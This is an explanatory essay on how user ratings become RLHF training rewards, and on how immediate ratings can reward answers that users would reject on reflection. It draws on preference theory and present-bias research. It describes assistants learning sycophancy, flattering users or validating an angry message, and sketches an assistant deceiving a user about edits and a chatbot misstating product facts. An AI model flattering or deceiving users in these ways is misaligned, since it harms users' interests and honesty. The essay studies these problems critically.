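# When user ratings reward AI behavior that users would reject on reflection

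## How ratings of chat answers become a training reward

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's ratings of earlier answers. Companies collect many of these ratings, build a model that predicts them, and train the assistant to write answers that the model scores highly. Most people rate an answer during the chat or just after it. Some would rate it differently after thinking it over or seeing how things turned out, and in those cases the assistant learns from ratings that users would change.

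In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant late one night for help with an angry message to a sister. The user sees two answers. Answer A praises the draft and sharpens the wording. Answer B suggests waiting until morning and points out the user's part in the quarrel. The user rates A higher, sends the message, and regrets it the next morning. The company has a record that the user preferred A, but not that the user later regretted sending the message.

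In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent relatives, ex-partners and romantic interests messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many then told it they regretted doing so. The researchers' summary, which paraphrases users to protect their privacy, includes the phrases "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Only about one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that someone had acted on Claude's help in a way that went against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return to the chat to report it.

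### Where the ratings come from

Developers train AI models on preference data, which are records of the answers people chose or rated highly. The classic way to collect these data is to pay people to compare answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the team of about 40 contractors who did this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

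The work has grown a great deal since then. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. On one such project, described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), the contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers using an instruction guide. A single human comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to "A beat B" before training.

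Users supply other data for free when they tap a thumbs-up or a heart under an answer, or pick one of two answers shown side by side. These are immediate ratings, meaning a score, thumb or choice that someone gives during the chat or just after it. Companies also track what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. One signal was whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. Meta also ran week-long A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users, and compared how much each group engaged with the characters. OpenAI runs A/B tests too, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the things the company measures.

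Paid raters judge answers from a different position than users do. A contractor who reads the request about the sister is not angry and has no stake in the quarrel. Contractors also follow instructions. In the Project Lily documents that Cox saw, raters are directed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, where sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. A rater with that guide might well choose B. But a guide can also have the opposite effect. Meta's annotators, for example, ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. The contractor also knows less than the user, and can't tell whether the sister has behaved badly for years or find out what happened after the message was sent.

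Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers. Splitting the two roles might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations awkward to rate, because somebody has to pick an answer and continue the conversation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for training on users' feedback because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so their ratings reflect the researchers' idea of what people want. The team, at Meta, trained on the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.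 This is a correlation, and people do return to things they would rather use less. Users also tend not to reward an answer that turns them down, so the model trained on hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. This matters for the sister example because Answer B is close enough to a refusal that it might be scored low too.

Both groups can also be careless. One contractor told Cox of choosing at random, or of picking the worst answer on purpose. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a simple model of the careless user. If a fully attentive user would choose A with probability p, then a real user chooses A with probability

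1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where η (eta) runs from 0, for someone who tosses a coin, to 1, for someone who pays full attention. Suppose attentive users would pick A 60% of the time and η is 0.5. The records then show 55%. Inattention of this kind drags the result toward an even split but never past it, and with enough data a developer can still see which answer people liked better. More data does nothing about a leaning that most users share at the moment they rate.

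### From a choice to a number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these records into behavior. Lambert sets out the standard procedure in three steps.

1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on example conversations until it reliably answers questions.
2. They collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer.
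3. The assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started.

People take part in the second step, and the reward model replaces them in the third. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. It uses the same kind of data, so any flaws in the ratings affect it too.

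In the sister example, the second step receives three pieces of text: the user's request, the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B. The reward model gives each answer a single number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as r_A rises further above r_B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

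Now suppose 100 users face this same pair of answers, and 55 choose A. The best-fitting reward difference is the one that makes the formula equal 0.55. Solving for it gives

r_A − r_B = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

A 75 to 25 split between two answers would give a reward difference of about 1.10, and a 90 to 10 split would give about 2.20. Only the difference affects the predictions, so adding ten points to both rewards would leave them unchanged.

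The difference is 0.20 whether the 55 people loved answer A or barely preferred it, and however many of them regretted their choice the next day. If the company had asked all 100 users again a day later, and 20 of the 55 had switched to B while nobody switched to A, the split would be 35 to 65. The same formula would then give a difference of about −0.62, and training would favor B. Bradley-Terry works equally well with these later ratings, but developers mostly use early ones.

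### What else goes into training

Ratings are no longer the only source of reward. For some tasks, such as math problems with known solutions or code that must pass a test, a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its public *Model Spec* (2025). Anthropic pioneered constitutional AI, in which a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices are used as preference data. Lambert puts the cost of a judgment by an AI at less than a cent, which makes this approach attractive.

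Companies combine several reward signals. OpenAI has described rewarding answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec and liked by users. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central role in training, and Lambert reports that the leading labs guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

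How much the other sources help depends on the request. No program can check whether a message to a sister is a good idea. A written standard against flattery would count against answer A, but a person or a model still has to judge whether a particular sentence is flattery or fair support. Training relies most on judgment for personal advice, which is also where the night-time and morning verdicts seem most likely to differ.

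### What the method assumes about choice

RLHF is based on an idea from economics called revealed preference, which holds that what people do shows what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces both RLHF and DPO to this idea and criticizes AI researchers for largely adopting it without considering alternatives. In the formal version, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), each person has a utility function, which measures how good things are for them, and their choices are noisy evidence of it. The reward model is meant to estimate that function from the choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the term "preferentist" for a broader view, that an assistant is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible.

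The assumption is appealing partly because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply to an angry person. Lambert notes that people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer. Users also know things about their own lives that no developer does, and taking their choices at face value avoids the arrogance of deciding for them.

The user in the example picks A at midnight. Suppose the same user calls the sister at eight the next morning to apologize. Both actions reveal something, and revealed preference alone gives no reason to treat either one as the real want and the other as noise. In practice, training treats the midnight choice as the real want by default, because the company logged that choice and never saw the call. Lambert passes on a related worry from economists, that a choice is a fact about what someone did, and no conclusion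 about what *ought* to happen follows from that fact alone.

### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on immediate ratings has five parts, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. **Ratings record how an answer strikes people at that moment.** This fits a user's thumbs-up better than a contractor's score, which partly records what the guide asked for. Some ratings may record nothing much at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no real preference to report. In its experiments, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

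2. **For some kinds of answer, the same people would judge otherwise on reflection.** "Some" matters here, since few people change their minds overnight about a bug fix that works. So does "the same people". A contractor who prefers B to the user's A has shown only that two people disagree.

3. **Training on ratings makes those answers more common.** A biased rating does harm only if it gets through to the assistant's behavior. Other rewards, for accuracy or for keeping to a written standard, might cancel it out.

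4. **Where the two judgments conflict, the reflective one should guide training.** No experiment can settle this one by itself. *Position* (2026) faults RLHF for assuming that raters give a coherent and "normatively correct" signal, one that tracks what is actually right. Fair enough, but the morning verdict needs a defense as well. Perhaps the sister needed to hear it, and the regret is only a dislike of conflict.

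5. **The reflective judgment can be obtained well enough to train on.** Asking people again takes time and money, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. A small, skewed sample of second thoughts could conceivably train a worse assistant than a flood of first impressions.

If premise 2 is false, the users' first impressions were fine. If premise 4 is false, users do change their minds, but developers have no duty to side with the later view. The most uncomfortable possibility is that only premise 5 is false, because developers would then be training on ratings they have good reason to distrust and would have nothing better to use.

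## What it means to reject an answer on reflection

The claim that some users would judge an answer differently "on reflection" is vague unless we specify which judgment we mean. The user who sent the angry message to a sister could judge Answer A at midnight, again after twenty minutes of thought, and again once the sister has replied. The user might also wish not to be someone who enjoys cutting messages. A fifth judgment is the one the user would make with knowledge they never get. These judgments can all differ, and a company can easily collect some of them but can never collect the fifth.

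### Five judgments of one answer

The immediate rating is the easiest of the five to observe, because the company logs the thumb, score or choice as it happens. But the log doesn't contain the user's reason. At midnight the user might choose A for its wording while doubting the whole plan. The rating also depends on the form of the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences, including the finding that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

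A reflective preference is what a person favors after actually thinking the matter over, not a guess about what they would favor if they did. If the user rereads the draft at 12:20, weighs what it might do to the family and now favors B, that is a reflective preference, and it exists before the sister has received anything. An outsider can observe it only once the user has done the thinking and someone has asked about it. Before the user reflects, the preference may not exist. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is based on the view that people in new situations mostly form their preferences by reflecting, and rarely have them beforehand. If so, a reflective preference always belongs to a particular time. The user may think equally hard at 12:20 and at breakfast and reach different conclusions, and the questions that prompt the thinking can affect which one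 they reach.

A hindsight judgment is a person's verdict on an answer after seeing its outcome. Nobody can collect one before then, and the user sees only the outcome of the answer they followed. The user who sent the message knows how the sister took it, but will never know what would have happened if they had followed Answer B.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal version of the difference between looking forward and looking back. In simplified form, the value that a person expects just after a chat is

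foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

where s runs over the possible situations, U(s) is how good each one would be for the person, and b(s) is the probability the person gives it after reading the AI's answer. The hindsight value keeps the same U(s) but replaces b(s) with probabilities that the chat can't influence. Suppose a repaired relationship counts as +1 and a broken one as −1. After reading A, the user thinks the message has an 80% chance of bringing the sister round, so the foresight value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the real chance is 30%, the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The user wants the same thing in both calculations, and A earned its rating by raising the user's hopes. This hindsight value is an average over the outcomes that might follow, though, while a real person looking back sees only one of them.

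A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes two drug addicts. Both want to take the drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt describes what moves him as "a force other than his own", as quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on.

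Frankfurt also separates wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving, so as to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. The unwilling addict has a wish about which desire should lead to action, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Such wishes matter most for chat answers. The user may want the cutting message but not want anger to determine the wording. People can report these wishes at any time, even before a chat begins, for example by writing a standing instruction that tells the assistant not to flatter them. Some users, though, may love flattery and be happy that they do, like Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with the addiction.

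An idealized preference is what a person would favor under better conditions than the actual ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defines one kind, informed preferences, as those a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work against the type he has. His informed preference is for the medicine that works, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi says informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly and that other people can only infer.

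Ron's case is easy because he wants to get well. In the sister's case, somebody has to choose what "better conditions" means. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists candidates that include full information, vivid imagination, freedom from bias, and more willpower or empathy. These may lead to different choices. With more empathy for the sister, a user might decide not to send the message, but with more willpower, the same user might finally say what they have been putting off for years.

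### Why the later verdict can differ

Suppose a user picks answer A at midnight and later prefers answer B. There are at least five possible reasons for the change, and they require different remedies.

The answer may have contained something false. Perhaps A told the user that the sister had no legal right to a share of their mother's house, when she does. Thinking harder won't help, because the user would be reasoning from the wrong facts. The remedy is a more accurate assistant, or a correction before the user rates the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a small trial in which people rated chatbot answers at the time and again about two days later. One participant had emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, completely confident because ChatGPT had described it. A colleague replied that the policy was no longer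 in force, and after checking, the participant thought less of the answer.

Or the user may already think at midnight that B is wiser and pick A anyway, much as the unwilling addict takes the drug. More information would not help this user, but a decision made in advance might, such as an instruction to the assistant, written on a calm afternoon, to hold any message to family until morning. Economists explain many reversals of this kind by present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now. Harsanyi thinks that an addict who seriously wants to quit, and shows it by seeking medical help, really does prefer to quit, even if the addict seldom manages to resist the drug. The afternoon instruction would be similar evidence of what the user really prefers.

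A passing mood leaves the same record as weak self-control, but the angry user sincerely believes at midnight that A is the better answer. Asking at the time whether sending the message is wise can separate the two cases, because the weak-willed user says no and the angry user says yes. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that states such as hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risks. Asking again the next morning may not be enough, because a user who feels guilty at breakfast may be no more clear-headed than one who was furious at midnight. The same verdict on several different days would be more convincing.

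Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the outcome. The sister might have taken a reasonable message very badly because she had lost her job that afternoon, which the user couldn't have known even after calming down. A developer can't prevent the individual case, but by collecting outcomes from many users, it might find that late-night messages go wrong often enough for the assistant to mention the risk.

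Finally, the user's values may have changed. Two years later the user has children, cares much more about keeping the family together, and would no longer choose A. The midnight rating correctly recorded what the user valued then, so the developer should leave it unchanged, but the assistant should answer differently from now on.

The problem is harder if the assistant helped cause the change. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might call its effect brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading it. He considers a test that counts against persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that illegitimate. An assistant that agreed with a user about the sister for two years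 could produce the same kind of sincere, lasting approval, which would make the user's later verdict poor evidence that the assistant had been right.

Choices alone don't reveal which of these causes is at work. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that laypeople's hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney shifted within days. The researchers concluded that they needed richer data, such as people's reasons, to explain why. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked participants for their reasons in interviews. Some had tried the answer out, some had checked it against other sources, and others had reread the original exchange, which led one participant to notice how readily the chatbot approved of everything. Reflection can also lead people to rate an answer higher. Another participant raised the chatbot's scores for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the topic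 of a school project.

An unchanged verdict is ambiguous too. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. The user who still likes A at breakfast may like it partly because they chose it.

### Disapproval, harm to others and paid raters

Someone who dislikes angry messages may claim that the user would dislike them too after some thought, but this claim is suspiciously convenient. In research described on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, observers tended to see a person's good desires as more a part of that person's true self than the bad ones, even when the person had rejected the good desire. An observer's guess about what the user "really" wants is therefore likely to lean toward what the observer approves of. One check is to suppose that the user thinks it over for a week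 and still favors the angry message. A critic who would still object was expressing disapproval rather than predicting what the user would prefer on reflection.

Acting on that disapproval can amount to paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry sets three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes this will benefit them. Showing the user Answer B next to Answer A does not meet the first condition. An assistant that softened the draft for the user's own good, while telling the user the draft was as sharp as before, would meet all three, even if the user was grateful later.

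The entry also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. A weak paternalist would restrain someone who jumps from a window expecting to float, but not someone who jumps because they think it important to be spontaneous. Appealing to the user's own later judgment is closer to weak paternalism, because the user wants peace with the sister and has picked a poor way to get it. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar line, warning that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, however good the intentions. Concern for a user's welfare also differs somewhat from concern for their reflective preference. Anthropic says that sycophancy may be what someone wants to hear at the moment but may ultimately jeopardize their long-term wellbeing.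 A user could think carefully about flattery, want more of it, and still be harmed by it.

Harm to the sister is a separate objection. A user could calmly plan for several weeks to humiliate her, send the message and be delighted with the result. This user's later verdicts would match their immediate rating, but the message would be just as cruel. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent from their study, on the grounds that an assistant shouldn't empower harmful aims. Any rule against helping such users has to be based on the interests of other people.

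When a paid rater prefers B, that is another person's judgment, not the user's own judgment on reflection. A calm rater might be a tolerable stand-in for a user in a passing mood, but offers much less protection against a false claim. Liang and colleagues note that a separate evaluator also forms beliefs about the outcome by reading the AI's output. If A is wrong about the mother's house, that error can mislead the rater as easily as the user.

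### Four hard cases

A widow asks an assistant whether she could have saved her husband by calling an ambulance sooner. In one answer, the assistant truthfully reminds her that she did what she could with what she knew. In the other, it analyzes his symptoms hour by hour. She rates the comforting answer higher, and quite possibly there is nothing wrong with that. She may think about it for months and still be glad she got comfort. Harsanyi holds that when dying patients risk addiction to their painkillers, their own considered judgment settles what is in their interest. He presumes that most would keep taking the drugs. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think clearly in torment. People differ about this, so we shouldn't assume that reflection always favors the more demanding answer.

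Comfort based on a lie is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who tells a woman that her husband died instantly when his car went off a bridge, although his death was ghastly. She may be grateful for the rest of her life. Her idealized preference depends on how much she would mind the deception if she knew about it, and nobody can ask her that without revealing it. Harsanyi presumes that people's informed preferences give less weight to pleasures that rest on a mistake, but he treats those preferences as decisive and allows for exceptions.

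A student with an assignment due at nine may rate a finished solution above a patient lesson. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates Frankfurt's idea with the sentence "I want to want to concentrate on my work." A student who would say this has a second-order preference for the lesson, even while giving the solution a thumbs-up. Another student, stuck in a compulsory course they will never use, may have no such preference. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, and compare it to someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters when a person needs the skill to understand the world or to act on their own values, which could easily be true of a future engineer who skips the calculus. The hindsight judgment also depends on when someone asks for it, because a student who is pleased with the assistant after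 getting a good mark on Friday may change their mind after failing the exam in June.

The third case is a person who believes something false and never regrets it. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a chatbot tells a shopper who wants an 8K television that two of the three models on offer have that resolution, when none of them does. If the shopper buys one and never notices, the immediate rating is good and thinking it over changes nothing. The shopper looks back on the purchase with satisfaction, so a search for regret would miss this case. Only the idealized preference goes against the answer, because the shopper would have turned the television down knowing the facts. Harsanyi would say that the shopper is living in "a fool's paradise", which people generally don't want even if they can't tell the difference. The measure of true utility in the television experiment fits his view,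 since it scores any purchase that fails the shopper's requirement at −1, whether or not the shopper finds out.

Bad luck can turn users against good advice. Suppose an assistant recommends a flight that is on time 95% of the time over one that is on time 70% of the time. The airline cancels the recommended flight, the traveler misses a wedding, and the assistant gets a thumbs-down. The traveler's hindsight judgment is against the advice, but their reflective preference could still support it if they can separate the quality of the decision from its result, which is hard to do right after missing the wedding.

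The idealized preference depends on whether "all the relevant information" includes the cancellation. If it does, the traveler would have preferred the other flight. Harsanyi notes that nobody can really predict the future, and proposes that people work with a list of likely scenarios and reasonable probabilities for them. By that standard, the advice was good. Bad luck also matters less as the number of ratings grows. Of 1,000 travelers on the better flight, about 50 will have a complaint, compared with 300 out of 1,000 on the other. A developer who hears from all of them will favor the better flight, but may not after hearing from only a few angry travelers.

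The definitions can conflict even without deception or bad luck. Imagine a user who grew up believing that apologies are for the weak. Whenever they think calmly about their sister, they want to make peace, but they wish they didn't. Their reflective preference is for B, and their second-order preference is for A. The Pomona College notes raise the question of whether a person in roughly this position might be freer acting on the desire they wish they didn't have. They also raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second order, since people can have wishes about their second-order wishes too. Deciding which of these preferences deserves more weight takes a moral argument as well as a definition.

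The verdicts below are based on the assumptions that the comfort offered to the widow is truthful, the student wants to master the subject, and the shopper never learns the truth.

| Judgment | When others can observe it | Comfort in grief | Solution without a lesson | False belief, never regretted | Good advice, bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating: a thumb, score or choice during or just after the chat | At once | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves, before the cancellation |
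| Reflective preference: what the person favors after actually thinking it over | After the person has thought and someone asks | Probably approves | Probably rejects | Approves | Approves, if the person can set the result aside |
| Hindsight judgment: the person's verdict after seeing what came of it | After the outcome | Probably approves | Approves on Friday, rejects in June | Approves | Rejects |
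| Second-order preference: which preferences the person wants to have or act on | Whenever the person reports it | Approves, unless she wishes she wanted the analysis | Rejects | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |
| Idealized preference: what the person would favor under better conditions | Never directly | Depends on the conditions | Probably rejects | Rejects | Approves, given the odds at the time |

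## Present bias and what it explains about ratings

Many people make sensible plans but abandon them when the time comes to act. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually anyone choosing in February would take the seven hours, but that most of us would still put the job off when April 1 came. They call this tendency present bias. It might explain the user who picks Answer A at midnight while already thinking that B is wiser, and their model is precise enough to calculate when that explanation works.

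### How the model works

In the model, a person who decides today values each option at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad the option makes today, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on. The δ (delta) stands for ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of each further day by the same proportion and never makes someone reverse a plan by itself. The β (beta) stands for present bias and multiplies the value of every day except today. Leaving δ aside, someone with β = 0.5 gives any future pleasure or trouble half the weight it would have today, and someone with β = 1 has no present bias.

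Phelps and Pollak proposed the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson applied it to conflicts within one person. He called it quasi-hyperbolic because it is a simpler approximation of the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people.

Plans reverse because β applies to a different set of days each morning. On Monday, both Tuesday and Wednesday are in the future, so β reduces their weight equally and doesn't affect how they compare. On Tuesday, it reduces only Wednesday's weight.

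Suppose Answer A, the sharpened message to the sister, gives the user 6 units of satisfaction tonight and 10 units of trouble tomorrow, while B gives 0 on both days. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, A is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 tonight, so the user picks A. A week earlier, both the satisfaction and the trouble would have been in the future, and A would have been worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, so the same user with the same information would have picked B.

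A second user has no present bias but wrongly expects the sister to be only mildly annoyed, and counts that annoyance as −4. This user values A at 6 − 4 = 2 and also picks it, so the company logs the same choice.

| User | Value of A tonight | Value of A a week ahead | Value of A tonight, knowing the cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.5), expects a cost of 10 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| No present bias, expects a cost of 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

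Asking earlier changes only the first user's choice, while correcting the facts changes only the second's. A company couldn't tell from a log of midnight choices which kind of user it has. A bad rating on the following evening wouldn't help either, because both users live through the same two days, which total 6 − 10 = −4. To find out, the company would need to vary when it asks or what the user knows.

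### Knowing your own weakness

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive people, who believe they will stick to today's plans. The difference does not affect a one-off choice between now and a fixed later date, so both kinds of user would pick A tonight. It matters when the same choice recurs or when people can prepare for it.

In one of their examples, a person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is 0.5. The best plan is to write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. The naive person compares losing 3 that day with losing 5 a week later, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. The comparison is 5 against 4 on the second Saturday and 8 against 6.5 on the third, so the naive person goes both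 times. They write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best film, after sincerely intending each week to write it the next. The sophisticated person also goes to the first film, but realizes on the second Saturday that waiting would mean waiting until the fourth. Losing 13 then feels like losing 6.5, which is more than 5, so the sophisticated person writes the report that day.

Self-knowledge can also make things worse. Suppose the person has a coupon for only one of the four films. The naive person plans to hold out for the best one but gives in a week early. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, sees no point in holding out on the second, and so uses the coupon on the first, when the worst film is showing. A student who thinks "I'll end up letting it write my essays anyway, so why not this one" reasons in much the same way.

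Sophisticated people have a reason to limit their own options in advance, using what economists call a commitment device. Laibson compares some of these devices to the goose that laid the golden eggs. A pension or a house benefits its owner over many years but loses much of its value if the owner tries to get everything out at once, which protects the savings from the owner's impatience. In a chat, a user can make a similar commitment by writing a standing instruction in a calm moment, though a naive user sees no need for one.

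Many people seem to be naive. In a later lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes an experiment by Fedyk that estimated participants' actual β at 0.82. Participants guessed 0.87 for other people, which is close, but 1.03 for themselves. Laibson says he bought a $3,000 treadmill and used it fewer than ten times.

The lecture also lists how many people accept a commitment device when offered one. At a bank in the Philippines, 28.4% of clients took up a savings account that locked their money away until they reached a goal. In another trial, 11% of smokers agreed to deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Both offers helped on average. Smokers who got the offer, including those who turned it down, were three percentage points more likely to quit than a control group. So even if few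 users tell an assistant not to flatter them, the rest may not want flattery. Some may expect to see through it.

### Choosing snacks and films in advance

The most direct way to test for present bias is to ask people to choose something in advance, then let them choose again on the spot. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) did this in *Predicting Hunger* with 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a Mars bar or crisps. After a week, they returned with plenty of every snack and let people choose again.

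Of the 200 people, 101 chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 166 chose one on the spot. About 70 of the 99 who had planned to eat fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

People might just have misjudged how hungry they would be. To check, Read and van Leeuwen split them into four groups of 50, according to whether they made each choice after lunch or late in the afternoon. One group chose after lunch both times, so they could predict their later hunger from their current hunger. Their unhealthy choices still rose from 13 in advance to 35 on the spot. The researchers also told hesitant participants that they could take any snack they liked, which may have encouraged a few to switch.

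Hunger also affected choices for the following week. Among people due to get their snack after lunch, 22 of 50 picked something unhealthy if they were hungry when they made the advance choice, compared with 13 of 50 if they had just eaten. Asking in advance therefore doesn't guarantee a cool-headed answer. A user who writes a standing instruction while furious may write one that reflects that anger. The experiment ended when people got their snacks, so it didn't measure whether those who switched to an unhealthy snack regretted it or enjoyed it.

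*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) found a similar pattern with films. Participants chose from 24 videos, some lowbrow, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some highbrow, such as *Schindler's List*. According to Laibson's lecture, 66% chose a lowbrow film for that night, 37% for a week later and 29% for two weeks later. Present bias is probably only part of the explanation. Read and colleagues also found that people who pick several things at once like to mix them, so someone choosing three films together might include *Schindler's List* for variety.

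Outside the laboratory, the effect looks much smaller. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail company. Customers listed the films they wanted, kept up to three at home and paid no late fees. They were choosing for the future when they ordered a film, but for that night when they decided to play it. The researchers used a survey of 145 volunteers to score each film on how much it was something people feel they should watch rather than something they want to watch.

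Milkman and colleagues then looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had ordered one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the worthier film came first and 11.3% of the time when it came second. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers consider their estimate of the reversals conservative, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second one arrived. They also found that the delay shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which they take as a sign that people learn about their own present bias.

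### How strong present bias is

The β of 0.5 in the midnight example keeps the arithmetic simple, but measured values are usually much closer to 1 and depend on what people are choosing between.

Early experiments mostly offered people a choice between money now and more money later. In university lecture slides titled *Applications of Present Bias*, Bushong (2022) lists several problems with this method. Someone who takes $15 today may not spend it for a month, so the choice reveals little about when they want to enjoy the money. They may also take it now because they doubt that the later payment will come.

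Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), whose experiment Bushong describes in detail, used tedious work instead. Over seven weeks, 102 participants at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters. In week one they divided up the work for weeks two and three. When they divided it again in week two, with some of it due that day, they put off more of it until week three. Laibson's lecture gives the estimate for work as β = 0.927. When participants could make their original plan more binding for free, 59% did so, but almost nobody would pay for it. The same people showed little present bias about money, and those who were more impatient about work were hardly more impatient about money. Imai, Rutter and Camerer pooled many estimates of present bias and also found it weaker for money than for other rewards.

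These experiments may understate the effect. The Berkeley study randomly selected which of a person's many decisions would count, so no single decision was sure to have consequences. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. Most everyday temptations have certain consequences, including the option to send a message that is already on the screen.

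People can also put off planned work simply because they were too optimistic about how busy they would be. Gibson and co-authors tested this explanation by looking at how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of broken plans and were consistent with optimism. Optimists don't expect to break their plans, so they see little use for commitment devices, which may be one reason so few people take them up.

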